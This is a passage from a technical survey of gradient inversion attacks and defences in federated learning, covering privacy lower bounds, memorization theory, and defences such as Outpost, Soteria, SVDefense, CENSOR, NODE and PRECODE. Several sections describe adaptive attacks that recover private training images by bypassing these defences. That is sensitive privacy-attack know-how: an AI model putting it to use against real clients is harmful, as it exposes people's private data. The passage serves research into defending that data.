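The bounds also describe the worst dataset for each algorithm. Any algorithm guaranteed to perform well on all problems is subject to them, because those problems include convex ones. But a particular network trained on real photographs could do better. The bounds apply to training loss, and Bassily and colleagues could show tightness only in certain ranges for the corresponding results on unseen data.

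VaultGemma shows how little the central formula predicts. The model has a billion weights and was trained with $\varepsilon = 2$ on a dataset of 12.7 billion sequences, so $\sqrt m/(\varepsilon N)$ is about 0.000001, yet it scored far below non-private models of its size. The unknown factor $LR$ and limited computing power may each explain some of this gap. The method that Bassily and colleagues used to reach their bound takes $N^2$ steps with one example each, or about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ steps for this dataset, whereas Google's training run used about $5 \times 10^{10}$ examples in total.

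The local formula implies a much larger loss of utility. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, messages from a million clients would be about as useful as 0.09 raw records. This calculation treats every weight as a separate unknown, although real gradients may vary mainly in far fewer directions. It still shows why a strong local guarantee for a full gradient is hard to combine with useful training.

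### Learning rare cases requires memorizing them

A separate argument applies to neural networks because it does not assume a convex loss. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups, a few common and many rare. One group might be photos of a particular bird species from a particular angle. A learner may have only one example of a rare group and no way to infer its label from the rest of the data.

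Feldman measures how much a model memorizes an example's label by comparing training with and without that example:

$$\text{memorization} = \Pr[\text{correct label} \mid \text{example included}] - \Pr[\text{correct label} \mid \text{example left out}]$$

A learner that has seen only one example of a kind can't tell whether the example represents a real group and should be memorized, or is so unusual that nothing like it will appear again and should be ignored. If the learner ignores all such examples, it misses many groups that will appear in the test data.

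To put a number on this, Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. Each single example that the model gets wrong raises its expected error by about 0.47/50,000. A learner that has to guess these labels among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, so its error rises by about

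$$0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 0.07.$$

The lowest possible error in this setting is about 15%, so refusing to memorize raises it to about 22%.

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. If the most likely label for a single example has probability $q$ given everything else the learner knows, Feldman proves that a private model's chance of getting the label right is on average at most

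$$e^{\varepsilon}q + \delta.$$

With ten equally likely labels, the limit is 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 60% at $\varepsilon = 1.8$. Above $\varepsilon = 2.3$ the formula gives no limit. With more possible answers, the limit holds at larger values of $\varepsilon$. If a fact has 100,000 equally plausible answers and appears in one training sequence, a model with $\varepsilon = 2$ has at most a 0.007% chance of giving the right one. If the fact appears in five sequences, the limit rises to about 22%, and with six there is no limit. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that private language models learned a fact only after several repeats.

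The loss of accuracy also differs between groups of people. Feldman calculated the loss for ten-class problems in which a model has at most a one-half probability of memorizing any label. This limit reduces accuracy by the same amount as $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$.

| Number of groups | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
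| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines 50,000 examples from a majority with 10,000 from an equally varied minority, the minority loses more than twice as much accuracy as the majority. A population with a harder problem also loses more accuracy, even when both populations contribute equally many examples. More data reduces the loss when the number of groups is fixed, but the loss need not shrink to zero if new rare groups keep appearing as the dataset grows.

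Experiments support the idea that memorized examples can be useful. In later work that Feldman describes, he and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. In MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they also found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one from the training set and one from the test set, where a model needed the training picture to classify the test picture correctly. Some memorized examples were outliers or had wrong labels, as the theory predicts.

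Brown and colleagues extended the theory in 2020 by showing that, for some kinds of data, an accurate model must memorize information about whole examples as well as their labels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a model combine rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

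Feldman's limit applies to the trained model, so it holds whether a client adds noise to its data or its gradient, or a server adds noise to the summed gradients. If the final model is differentially private, it can't rely heavily on any single example. Public data can relax the limit by making the label easier to predict. For example, a model that has already learned about a rare bird from public photographs doesn't need to memorize a private photograph of it.

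Encryption that hides only the updates avoids the limit because the final model can still memorize. The argument also does not prove that gradient inversion must succeed against an accurate model, because a model can memorize that an unusual photograph shows a bird without the server being able to reconstruct the photograph.

### How far each proof reaches

For defences in general, the proofs show that if a raw update would reveal something, the client must change the distribution of the update it sends to prevent that. Whether this change reduces utility depends on whether it remains in the final model, and no theorem here shows that it always must.

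For differential privacy, the proofs cover every mechanism that meets the stated guarantee, including noise, random rounding and methods not yet invented. On some problems, all such mechanisms must lose some accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on $\varepsilon$, the amount of data and how many rare cases it contains. The proofs don't restrict a defence with no stated $\varepsilon$. At very large $\varepsilon$, the loss they require is close to zero, which is consistent with the medical models that kept nearly all their accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10^9$.

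Results about particular perturbations are even narrower. The convergence floor and the Lipschitz bound on exact matching apply to added noise, each under its own assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also give separate theorems for noise and pruning, but these give only upper bounds on the utility loss. These bounds can rise as a client adds noise or prunes entries even if the actual loss stays at zero. The bound for noise also stops being informative at very low noise levels. If all 11.2 million entries of a ResNet-18 update have equal variance, the bound reaches its maximum, the model's entire utility, once the noise variance is about 1/3,300 of the update's.

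## Choosing which part of the gradient to perturb

Ordinary noise perturbs every entry of the gradient equally, although some entries reveal more about the private data than others and some matter more to training. If these are different entries, a client can perturb the revealing ones and leave the useful ones unchanged, which should protect the data with less loss of accuracy. Methods that target the perturbation this way often do better than ordinary noise, but none has removed the trade-off, and several fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

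### Layers and steps at high risk

*More Than Enough Is Too Much* (Wang, Hugh and Li, 2024) reports that the code for several attacks, including the 2019 one, starts the network with unusually large random weights, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With PyTorch's smaller default starting weights, the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were much noisier, and with a trained network they were barely recognisable. The paper's defence, Outpost, therefore adds more noise to layers whose weights are more spread out.

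At local step $i$, a client using Outpost does the following:

1. Decide at random whether to perturb the gradient, with probability $1/(1+0.1i)$. The client always perturbs the first step.
2. Set the smallest 80% of entries in each layer to zero.
3. Find the 40% of entries in each layer with the highest Fisher information, which estimates from squared gradients how much a weight matters to the model.
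4. Add Gaussian noise to those entries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the variance of the layer's weights.

The probability falls to 50% at step 10 and 11% at step 80, because updates leak less after many local steps. In a test with 100 clients and a small network, Outpost reduced accuracy by 3.28% on EMNIST and 2.19% on CIFAR-10, while Laplacian noise reduced it by 8.5% and 16.9%.

Outpost did much worse in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 61.7%. Clients in that test took only one local step per round, and Outpost always perturbs the first step, so it perturbed every step. Over 80 local steps, it would perturb about 27% of them. The generative attack CI-Net still reached an SSIM of 0.94 against Outpost, compared with 0.99 without a defence. The spread of a layer's weights may therefore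 be a poor guide to how much its gradient leaks.

### The layer that encodes the picture

*Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020) introduced Soteria, which protects a single fully connected layer. The division attack shows that this layer's gradient reveals the network's internal summary of the picture. Soteria looks for a small change to the summary that would make a picture reconstructed from it very different from the original. The client makes this change by setting some of the layer's gradient entries to zero and sends the gradients of all the other layers unchanged.

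The original tests of Soteria on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found strong protection with no loss of accuracy. Yue and colleagues point out that Soteria offers no provable privacy protection, despite its paper's title. It is also slow. In the tests reported in *A Unified Control Framework*, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 9,349 seconds with Soteria and 84 seconds without a defence.

Soteria's main weakness is that it changes so little of the gradient. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the protected last layer has 5,130 of the 11.2 million parameters, or less than 0.05%. Balunović and colleagues could therefore get around the defence by ignoring that layer.

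### Weighing leakage against usefulness

Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, work out how much noise each entry should get. Let $g_i$ be an entry of the gradient, $v_i$ the variance of the noise added to it, and $s_i$ its sensitivity, meaning how fast the entry changes as the private picture changes. If the picture has $d$ values, the expected squared error of any reconstruction is at least

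$$\frac{d^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i s_i^2/v_i\right] + d\,\lambda_P}.$$

The sum measures how much information the noisy gradient carries about the picture. Sensitive entries with little noise add the most to it. The term $\lambda_P$ measures how much the attacker already knows about pictures, and is close to zero when the attacker knows almost nothing. The bound follows from the Bayesian Cramér-Rao inequality, a standard limit on how accurately anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from noisy data. Under some smoothness conditions, the bound holds for every attack, including adaptive ones.

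To measure the harm to training, Chen and colleagues use the variance that the noise adds to the loss after one small step, which is proportional to $\sum_i g_i^2 v_i$. For a fixed amount of harm, the bound is highest when

$$v_i = \lambda\,\frac{s_i}{|g_i|},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. This is the version for a single picture; the general version uses averages over many pictures. Entries that reveal a lot and contribute little to training get the most noise.

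Suppose one entry has size 4 and sensitivity 1, and another has size 1 and sensitivity 4.

| Noise variances | Harm to training | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1 and 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Aimed: 0.53 and 8.5 | 17 | 3.8 |

For the same harm, aiming the noise cuts the leaked information by a factor of 4.5 and raises the guaranteed error of an attacker with no prior knowledge by the same factor. But if the sensitivities were 4 and 1, in proportion to the sizes, the formula would give both entries equal noise, and aiming would gain nothing. How much a client can gain therefore depends on how far leakage and usefulness are concentrated in different entries.

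Aimed noise still has a trade-off curve under this theory, since doubling every variance halves the leaked information and doubles the harm. In image classification tests, Chen and colleagues found that aimed noise and a similar form of aimed pruning gave better protection and utility than the standard versions.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker with a good image prior. Natural pictures contain little fine speckle, so they hardly vary in some directions. If the standard deviation in one such direction is 0.01, then $\lambda_P$ is at least 10,000, and the bound can't guarantee a mean squared error above 0.0001, however much noise the client adds. A reconstruction with that error has a PSNR of 40 decibels, which is nearly perfect, though the real error may be far larger.

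Chen and colleagues also adapt DP-SGD by clipping each entry to a range from $-P$ to $P$ and adding no noise to clipped entries. A clipped entry no longer changes when the picture changes slightly, so the formula counts its leakage as zero. However, the server sees values of exactly $P$ or $-P$ and learns which entries were largest in magnitude. Kato and colleagues showed that the positions of these entries can reveal a client's labels.

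### The weaker patterns within a layer

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a layer's weight gradient, written as a table of numbers, into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Luo and colleagues' method, SVDefense, keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. Removing a pattern changes nearly every entry of the table, so there are no zeros for an attacker to copy.

The client decides how many patterns to keep based on their entropy $e$, which is high when many patterns are about equally strong. It keeps just enough for their share of the total squared strength to exceed $1 - \exp(-0.3e)$. With ten equally strong patterns, the entropy is about 2.3 and the threshold is just under 50%, so the client keeps five. Luo and colleagues found that clients whose data come mostly from a few classes are easier to attack. These clients' gradients have lower entropy and therefore a lower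 threshold.

A lower threshold doesn't always remove more. If one pattern has 90% of the squared strength and nine others share the rest, the threshold is 15%. The client has to keep at least one pattern, so it still sends that 90%, compared with 50% in the balanced case.

In the extreme case of a single example, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer contains only one pattern, the neurons' errors times the layer's input, so SVDefense sends it unchanged. If the client also sends the bias gradient unchanged, an attacker can recover the layer's input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Bouros and Liavas use this kind of truncation in their attack to remove noise. The gradient of a convolutional layer contains many patterns even for one picture, so truncation can still hide much of it.

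SVDefense also multiplies each row of the table by the row's length before the decomposition and divides by it afterwards, which preserves large entries more accurately than small ones. Luo and colleagues chose this after a test on CIFAR-10 in which adding noise to the smallest 80% of entries gave better accuracy and better protection than adding it to the largest 20%. The comparison favours the small entries, though, because four times as many of them received noise. Outpost is based on the opposite view, that noise should go to the entries that matter most to the model.

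In the main tests, SVDefense reduced the PSNR of images reconstructed by Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 from 23.9 to 12.5 decibels, slightly below the 12.8 for Gaussian noise. The two defences differed much more in accuracy. On a spoken-keyword recognition task, the model scored 79.9% with SVDefense, 53.5% with Gaussian noise and 78.0% with no defence. SVDefense beat the undefended model probably because its server gives more weight to clients with balanced data.

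### Replacing the gradient with a perpendicular one

*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient altogether. For each layer, the client draws a random vector, removes the part that points along the true gradient, and rescales what remains to the true gradient's length. It makes 20 candidates this way, tries a training step with each, and sends the one that lowers the loss most.

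A step perpendicular to the gradient can't lower a convex loss. For example, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ equals 1 at the point (1, 0), where its gradient is (2, 0). A perpendicular step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1) and raises the loss to 1.01. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so some perpendicular steps do lower it, but the client can only find them by luck.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without CENSOR. *A Unified Control Framework* disputes this kind of result. It reports that an error in CENSOR's defence function gives the supposedly perpendicular gradient a positive cosine similarity with the true one, and that training may fail once the error is corrected, but it doesn't identify the error. CENSOR's published pseudocode has a related problem. The client starts with the raw gradient as its best candidate and sends it if no perpendicular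 candidate lowers the loss. With a convex loss, the client would always send the raw gradient.

The criticism dates from November 25, 2026, and Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have replied. Luo and colleagues' test results are consistent with the criticism. CENSOR kept accuracy close to the undefended level when clients used it only in the first few epochs, as its designers recommend. When they used it throughout training, accuracy fell by 14% on CIFAR-10 and by 8% to 18% on three other tasks.

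### NODE keeps the gradient and adds perpendicular noise

*A Unified Control Framework* proposes a method called NODE (near orthogonal gradient projection), which keeps the true gradient and adds noise perpendicular to it. The client first chooses $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the one it will send. If $\theta$ is the corresponding angle, so that $\cos\theta = \alpha$, the client then does the following:

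1. Compute the length of the gradient, $\|g\|$.
2. Draw a random Gaussian vector $\xi$.
3. Remove the part of $\xi$ that points along the gradient: $n = \xi - \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\|g\|^2}\,g$.
4. Rescale $n$ to the length $\|g\|\tan\theta$.
5. Send $g' = g + n$.

Suppose $g = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\xi = (1, 2)$. Removing the part of $\xi$ along the gradient leaves (−0.32, 0.24). With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\tan\theta$ is 4.9, so the client rescales this vector to a length of 24.5, giving (−19.6, 14.7). It then adds $g$ and sends (−16.6, 18.7). The sent vector is five times as long as the gradient, and its cosine similarity with the gradient is 0.2.

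In a large network, removing the part of the noise that lies along the gradient makes almost no difference to training, because random noise is already nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a ResNet-18, the removal changes the size of the step along the gradient by about 0.15%. NODE differs from ordinary noise mainly because its noise shrinks with the gradient. This removes the constant variance that stops noisy training short of the minimum, so *A Unified Control Framework* can prove that NODE reaches the same final loss as undefended training when the loss is strongly convex.

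However, the proof holds only for small learning rates. The largest permitted rate is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so it is 25 times smaller at $\alpha = 0.2$ than without a defence, and 100 times smaller at $\alpha = 0.1$. Averaging over many clients would relax this limit.

The proof also assumes that the client's gradient vanishes at the minimum, which may not be true with several clients. If two clients have gradients of +4 and −4 along some direction, their average is zero and training should stop, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ each client still adds noise of length 19.6. With several clients, the loss therefore has a floor again unless the model can fit every client's data so well that all the individual gradients vanish.

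### Whether NODE removes the trade-off

*A Unified Control Framework* compares NODE with other defences on CIFAR-10, using five attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues' attack | SSIM, CI-Net | Mean SSIM, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Pruning, 90% removed | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| DP-SGD, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
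| DP-SGD, $\sigma = 0.004$ | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Outpost | 61.7% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.5% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

NODE at $\alpha = 0.2$ has the highest accuracy of any defence in the table. It also protects better against CI-Net than the stronger DP-SGD setting, whose accuracy is five points lower. It has no such advantage against the diffusion attack DGGI, which reached an SSIM of 0.16 against both NODE and pruning. On chest X-rays, NODE at $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced CI-Net's SSIM from 0.95 to 0.06 and the model's accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3%.

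The paper also varies $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10, which traces a trade-off curve.

| $\alpha$ | Noise length, relative to the gradient | Accuracy | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.23% | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 90.74% | 0.561 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 90.30% | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 89.31% | 0.079 |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, NODE does not lower accuracy but gives almost no protection. Every setting that makes CI-Net's reconstructions clearly worse also lowers accuracy. NODE still has a better privacy-utility trade-off than DP-SGD in these tests. The tests used only three clients, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller with more.

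These results also show that Chen and colleagues' measure of harm is incomplete, because it counts only noise along the gradient. By that measure, NODE's noise would be harmless at any strength. Accuracy still falls, because real steps are large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, and noise in curved directions raises the loss even when it is perpendicular to the gradient.

The experiments don't show whether the perpendicular part of NODE is necessary. The paper presents the table above as evidence that it is, but the table varies only the amount of noise. A fairer test would compare NODE with ordinary Gaussian noise that shrinks in the same way.

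### NODE's claim to differential privacy

*A Unified Control Framework* claims that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with $\sigma = \tan\theta/b$, where $b$ limits how much longer one example's gradient can be than the average gradient. The proof uses $b$ times the average gradient's length as the clipping bound and $\tan\theta$ times that length as the noise level, then divides the noise level by the clipping bound. But DP-SGD requires both quantities to be independent of the private data, and here both depend on it through the average gradient's length.

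The claim is false, as the length of the sent vector shows. It is always exactly $\|g\|/\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and adding one person's photograph changes the length of the gradient from 1 to 1.1. The client sends a vector of length 5 without the photograph and 5.5 with it. If $S$ is the set of all vectors of length 5, the definition of differential privacy requires

$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta.$$

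No finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies this unless $\delta$ is 1, which would mean no privacy at all.

Rescaling every sent vector to the same length wouldn't fix the problem, because the angle is fixed too. An attacker with a list of candidate pictures can compute each candidate's gradient $c$ and check whether $\langle c, g'\rangle = \|c\|^2$. In the earlier example, the true gradient (3, 4) passes because its inner product with (−16.6, 18.7) is 25. The gradient (4, 3) has the same length but fails, with an inner product of −10. In a large network, a wrong candidate almost never passes, however similar it is to the right one. NODE adds no noise along the gradient's direction, so it can't make two similar candidates hard to tell apart, as ordinary Gaussian noise can.

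A client could restore the privacy guarantee by adding noise in every direction at a size fixed in advance, as DP-SGD does. This noise would not shrink with the gradient, so it would again keep the loss from falling below a certain level. The client could instead shrink the clipping bound and the noise together on a schedule chosen before training. That would keep the guarantee, but every extra step would still use up some of the privacy budget.

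NODE may prevent an attacker from reconstructing a picture from scratch, which is what the experiments measured. It offers no formal protection when the attacker has a short list of possibilities, such as a few diagnoses or a set of known photographs.

### Attacks adapted to these defences

Luo and colleagues attacked several of these defences on MNIST, first with the standard attack by Geiping and colleagues and then with a version adapted to each defence. The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions.

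| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack | How the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB | Copied the zeros |
| Dual gradient pruning | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB | Copied the zeros |
| CENSOR | 8.2 dB | 16.4 dB | Waited until clients stopped using it |

Against Soteria and dual gradient pruning, the adapted attack produced nearly perfect copies. On CIFAR-10, it did as well against Soteria as against no defence (24.1 and 23.9 decibels). In CENSOR's own adaptive test, the attacker averaged many random perpendicular gradients, which didn't improve the attack. The test was weak because random directions average out to almost nothing. A stronger attacker could use the fact that CENSOR preserves the length of each layer's gradient and sends a gradient perpendicular to the true one.

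To test Outpost and SVDefense, Luo and colleagues trained a network on defended gradients, using data like the victim's. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 17.1 decibels against Outpost, 15.9 against Gaussian noise and 14.3 against SVDefense. The comparison has no result for undefended gradients, so the attack's strength is hard to judge.

A more direct attack on SVDefense would compare the dummy gradient with the shared one only along the patterns that the client kept. The true picture's gradient would then match exactly, as it does when an attacker ignores the zeros in a pruned gradient. Luo and colleagues argue that such adaptations don't work against SVDefense, but an attacker doesn't have to undo the truncation to search for a picture that fits what remains.

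NODE has been tested against only the five existing attacks, none of them designed for it. An adaptive attacker could add two penalties to the search, one for violating the equation from the candidate test and one for departing from the known length of the gradient. Two equations are far too few to determine thousands of pixels, but they could help an attacker with a good image generator choose among realistic pictures.

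## Protecting the data or the model before the gradient is computed

The defences described so far change the gradient after the client has computed it. A client can instead change its training data, its model or the choice of which weights to share, and then send the resulting gradient. This is meant to avoid the trade-off, because nothing distorts the gradient afterwards. These methods often lose little accuracy in tests, but much of their protection comes from disrupting one kind of attack, and the best-tested version also needs ordinary noise added to the gradient.

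### A random layer inside the model

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021), in *PRECODE*, proposed a module for this purpose. It sits just before the network's last layer and receives $z$, the network's internal summary of the picture. The module, called a variational bottleneck, does the following:

1. A fully connected layer uses $z$ to compute a mean and a standard deviation for each of 256 numbers. Call these lists $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
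2. The module draws the 256 numbers at random: $b = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.
3. A second fully connected layer turns $b$ into a new summary, $\hat z$, which the last layer uses to classify the picture.

The training loss gains a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big), \qquad \beta = 0.001$$

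The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the learned distribution is from a standard normal distribution. It discourages the network from shrinking $\sigma$ to zero, which would remove the randomness. It doesn't guarantee a minimum $\sigma$, so PRECODE has no $\varepsilon$.

The client sends the true gradient of this randomised network. An attacker who runs the usual search makes a new random draw each time they test a dummy picture, so even the correct picture produces a different gradient from the one the client sent.

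Scheliga and colleagues tested the module against Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, using a fully connected network and LeNet, a small convolutional network.

| Defence | Accuracy, fully connected | SSIM, fully connected | Accuracy, LeNet | SSIM, LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 0.99 | 61.2% | 0.55 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 51.4% | 0.62 | 62.1% | 0.49 |
| Noise, 0.01 | 42.6% | 0.03 | 54.4% | 0.22 |
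| 10% pruned | 10.0% | 0.42 | 23.4% | 0.18 |
| PRECODE | 54.2% | 0.01 | 59.0% | 0.10 |

PRECODE protected best on both networks and was far more accurate than the heavier noise. It still lowered LeNet's accuracy by 2.2 points.

The pruning results are probably wrong. If the gradient entries followed a bell curve, the smallest 10% would make up about 0.05% of the gradient's squared length, so removing them should change almost nothing. In the same researchers' later tests, a similar network still scored 55.3% with 90% of its gradient entries removed, compared with 59.9% without a defence.

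### Ignoring the random part

A random layer near the end of a network doesn't stop the first layer's gradients from revealing the input. If the random draw changes the error of the earlier neuron with the private input (0.2, 0.9) from 0.5 to 0.3, the weight gradient becomes (0.06, 0.27) and the bias gradient becomes 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives (0.2, 0.9). An attacker can therefore recover a single picture exactly from a network that starts with a fully connected layer, whatever values the module draws.

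In *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) acknowledge this weakness and suggest removing the biases. That doesn't seem to be enough for single pictures, because without the bias gradient the attacker still has (0.06, 0.27), which is the picture at 0.3 times its true brightness.

They also designed a search that gets round their own module. In their analysis, the gradients of the module's second layer and the last layer were almost ten times as large as the others, so they dominated the comparison, and they pointed in a new direction at every step. The new attack leaves out the module and everything after it:

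$$\min_{x'} \; D\big([G_1, \dots, G_{B-1}],\, [G'_1, \dots, G'_{B-1}]\big)$$

Here $G_i$ is the client's gradient for layer $i$, $G'_i$ is the dummy's, $B$ is the position of the bottleneck and $D$ measures the distance. The earlier layers' gradients still depend somewhat on the random draw, because the backpropagated error reaches them through the bottleneck. On a fully connected network, the attack nevertheless raised the SSIM from 0.01 back to 1.00 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Compared with an attack on an undefended network, it needed 4.7 times as many search steps on MNIST and 3.3 times as many on CIFAR-10.

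The attack did worse on convolutional networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PRECODE reduced the attack's SSIM from 0.56 to 0.16 and hardly changed accuracy (79.5% without it, 79.2% with it). One likely reason is that a convolutional filter's gradient sums contributions from many image positions, each multiplied by its own error. The random draw changes these errors and therefore how the contributions are mixed, whereas in a fully connected layer it only rescales copies of the same input.

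Moving the module nearer the input randomises more of the gradient. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) finds that attack success falls close to 0% only when the module comes right after the first convolutional layer. There, the module's fully connected layers discard information about where things are in the image, which can lower accuracy, and they need many more weights. At the end of a ResNet-18, the module receives 512 values and adds about 0.4 million weights. After the first layer of a ResNet-18 built for small images, it would receive 65,536 values and add about 50 million weights, more than four times as many as the rest of the network has.

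### Combining the random layer with noise

The 2022 study's remedy was to add Gaussian noise to the gradients of the layers before the bottleneck and leave the others clean. These are the results for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with the new attack wherever the model contained the module:

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 1.00 |
| PRECODE alone | 59.8% | 1.00 |
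| Noise of 0.01 on every layer | 59.8% | 0.63 |
| PRECODE, noise of 0.01 on earlier layers | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| Noise of 0.1 on every layer | 55.7% | 0.04 |
| PRECODE, noise of 0.1 on earlier layers | 56.5% | 0.02 |

At a noise level of 0.01, the combination protected much better than noise alone and was only 0.3 points less accurate than the undefended model. But the accuracy and leakage figures come from different kinds of update. In the accuracy tests, clients trained on all 5,000 of their images before sending an update, while in the leakage tests the attacker saw the gradient of one image after a single step. The same amount of noise may therefore be larger relative to the update in one case than in the other.

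The clean layers could also leak information about the input. The gradient of the bottleneck's first layer is its error times the summary $z$, so for a single picture it contains a scaled copy of $z$. The random draw happens afterwards and doesn't affect $z$. An attacker could read off this copy and search for a picture whose summary points in the same direction. The attack in the 2022 study ignores that layer, so its failure doesn't show that leaving the layer clean is safe.

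*Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022; thoroughly revised December 2024) draws the more general lesson that randomness stops being an obstacle if an attacker imitates the client's random computation closely enough. Against PRECODE, the attacker could search for the random draw as well as the image, which adds 256 unknowns to the 3,072 pixel values of a small picture. The researchers found that no single defence protected the data well enough against attacks built on this principle. Only differential privacy noise combined with a random module cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%.

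This combination also gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy in their tests. PRECODE was meant to replace gradient perturbation but ended up needing it, and the 2022 results give an idea of how much combining noise with the module can reduce accuracy. The fully connected network lost 0.3 points with noise of 0.01, while the ResNet-18 lost 7.7 points with noise of 0.1, falling from 79.5% to 71.8%. The noise was added without clipping, so it provided no formal privacy guarantee.

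### Training on disguised pictures

A client can also leave the model alone and replace a private picture $x$ with a changed version $\tilde x$. It then trains on $\tilde x$ and sends the true gradient. Even a perfect attack recovers only $\tilde x$. Apart from the label, the gradient depends on $x$ only through $\tilde x$, so an attacker cannot learn more about $x$ from this gradient than $\tilde x$ contains.

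If the client blurs a scan until nobody could find the tumour, the model can't learn from the tumour either. Such a defence sacrifices little accuracy only when the private part of the image is different from the part the model needs, as when the client blurs a person's face and the model classifies their posture.

MixUp and InstaHide, the blending methods that Huang and colleagues tested, are early examples. Both can be written as formulas, and MixUp blends the labels in the same proportions as the pictures:

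$$\tilde x_{\text{MixUp}} = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \tilde x_{\text{InstaHide}} = s \odot \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \quad s_j \in \{-1, +1\}$$

A model can learn well from blended examples because blending discourages overconfident predictions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, MixUp slightly raised the accuracy of a model trained on pruned gradients, while InstaHide lowered it.

Blends become less safe when a picture appears in several of them. If a pixel is 0.2 in one picture and 0.9 in another, a half-and-half blend gives 0.55, and a blend with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.34. An attacker who knows the weights can solve these two equations for both original pixels. InstaHide's sign flips don't prevent this kind of attack, because an attacker can remove them by taking absolute values. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used these weaknesses to recover recognisable pictures from InstaHide's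 encodings.

Gao and colleagues tried ordinary image transformations in 2021. Their method searches for combinations, such as shifts and brightness adjustments, that make gradients hard to invert but keep the model accurate. It scores each combination by how well it resists a particular attack. Balunović and colleagues, who had bypassed Soteria, showed in 2022 that a stronger attack could still recover images early in training.

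Adding random noise to the pixels could in principle give a formal guarantee, but only with an enormous amount of noise. Two small colour pictures with values between 0 and 1 can be as far apart as $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Noise of 0.1 per pixel, which makes a picture visibly grainy, gives a $\rho$ of about 154,000 for one release. Lowering $\rho$ to 1 would require per-pixel noise 39 times as large as the difference between black and white.

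### Noise where a simulated attack succeeds

More recent methods try to disturb only the parts of a picture that leak. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, have each client attack itself first. The client uses a shadow model, an image generator pre-trained on public pictures of a similar kind, and works as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary update, but don't send it.
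2. Fine-tune the generator to reconstruct the private picture from that update. The client also shows it the true picture, which makes it a stronger attacker than a real one.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the original, and assign more noise to the areas that the generator reproduced accurately.
4. Find the areas that most influence the classifier's decision, and reduce the noise there.
5. Add the resulting noise map to the picture, train on it, and send that update.

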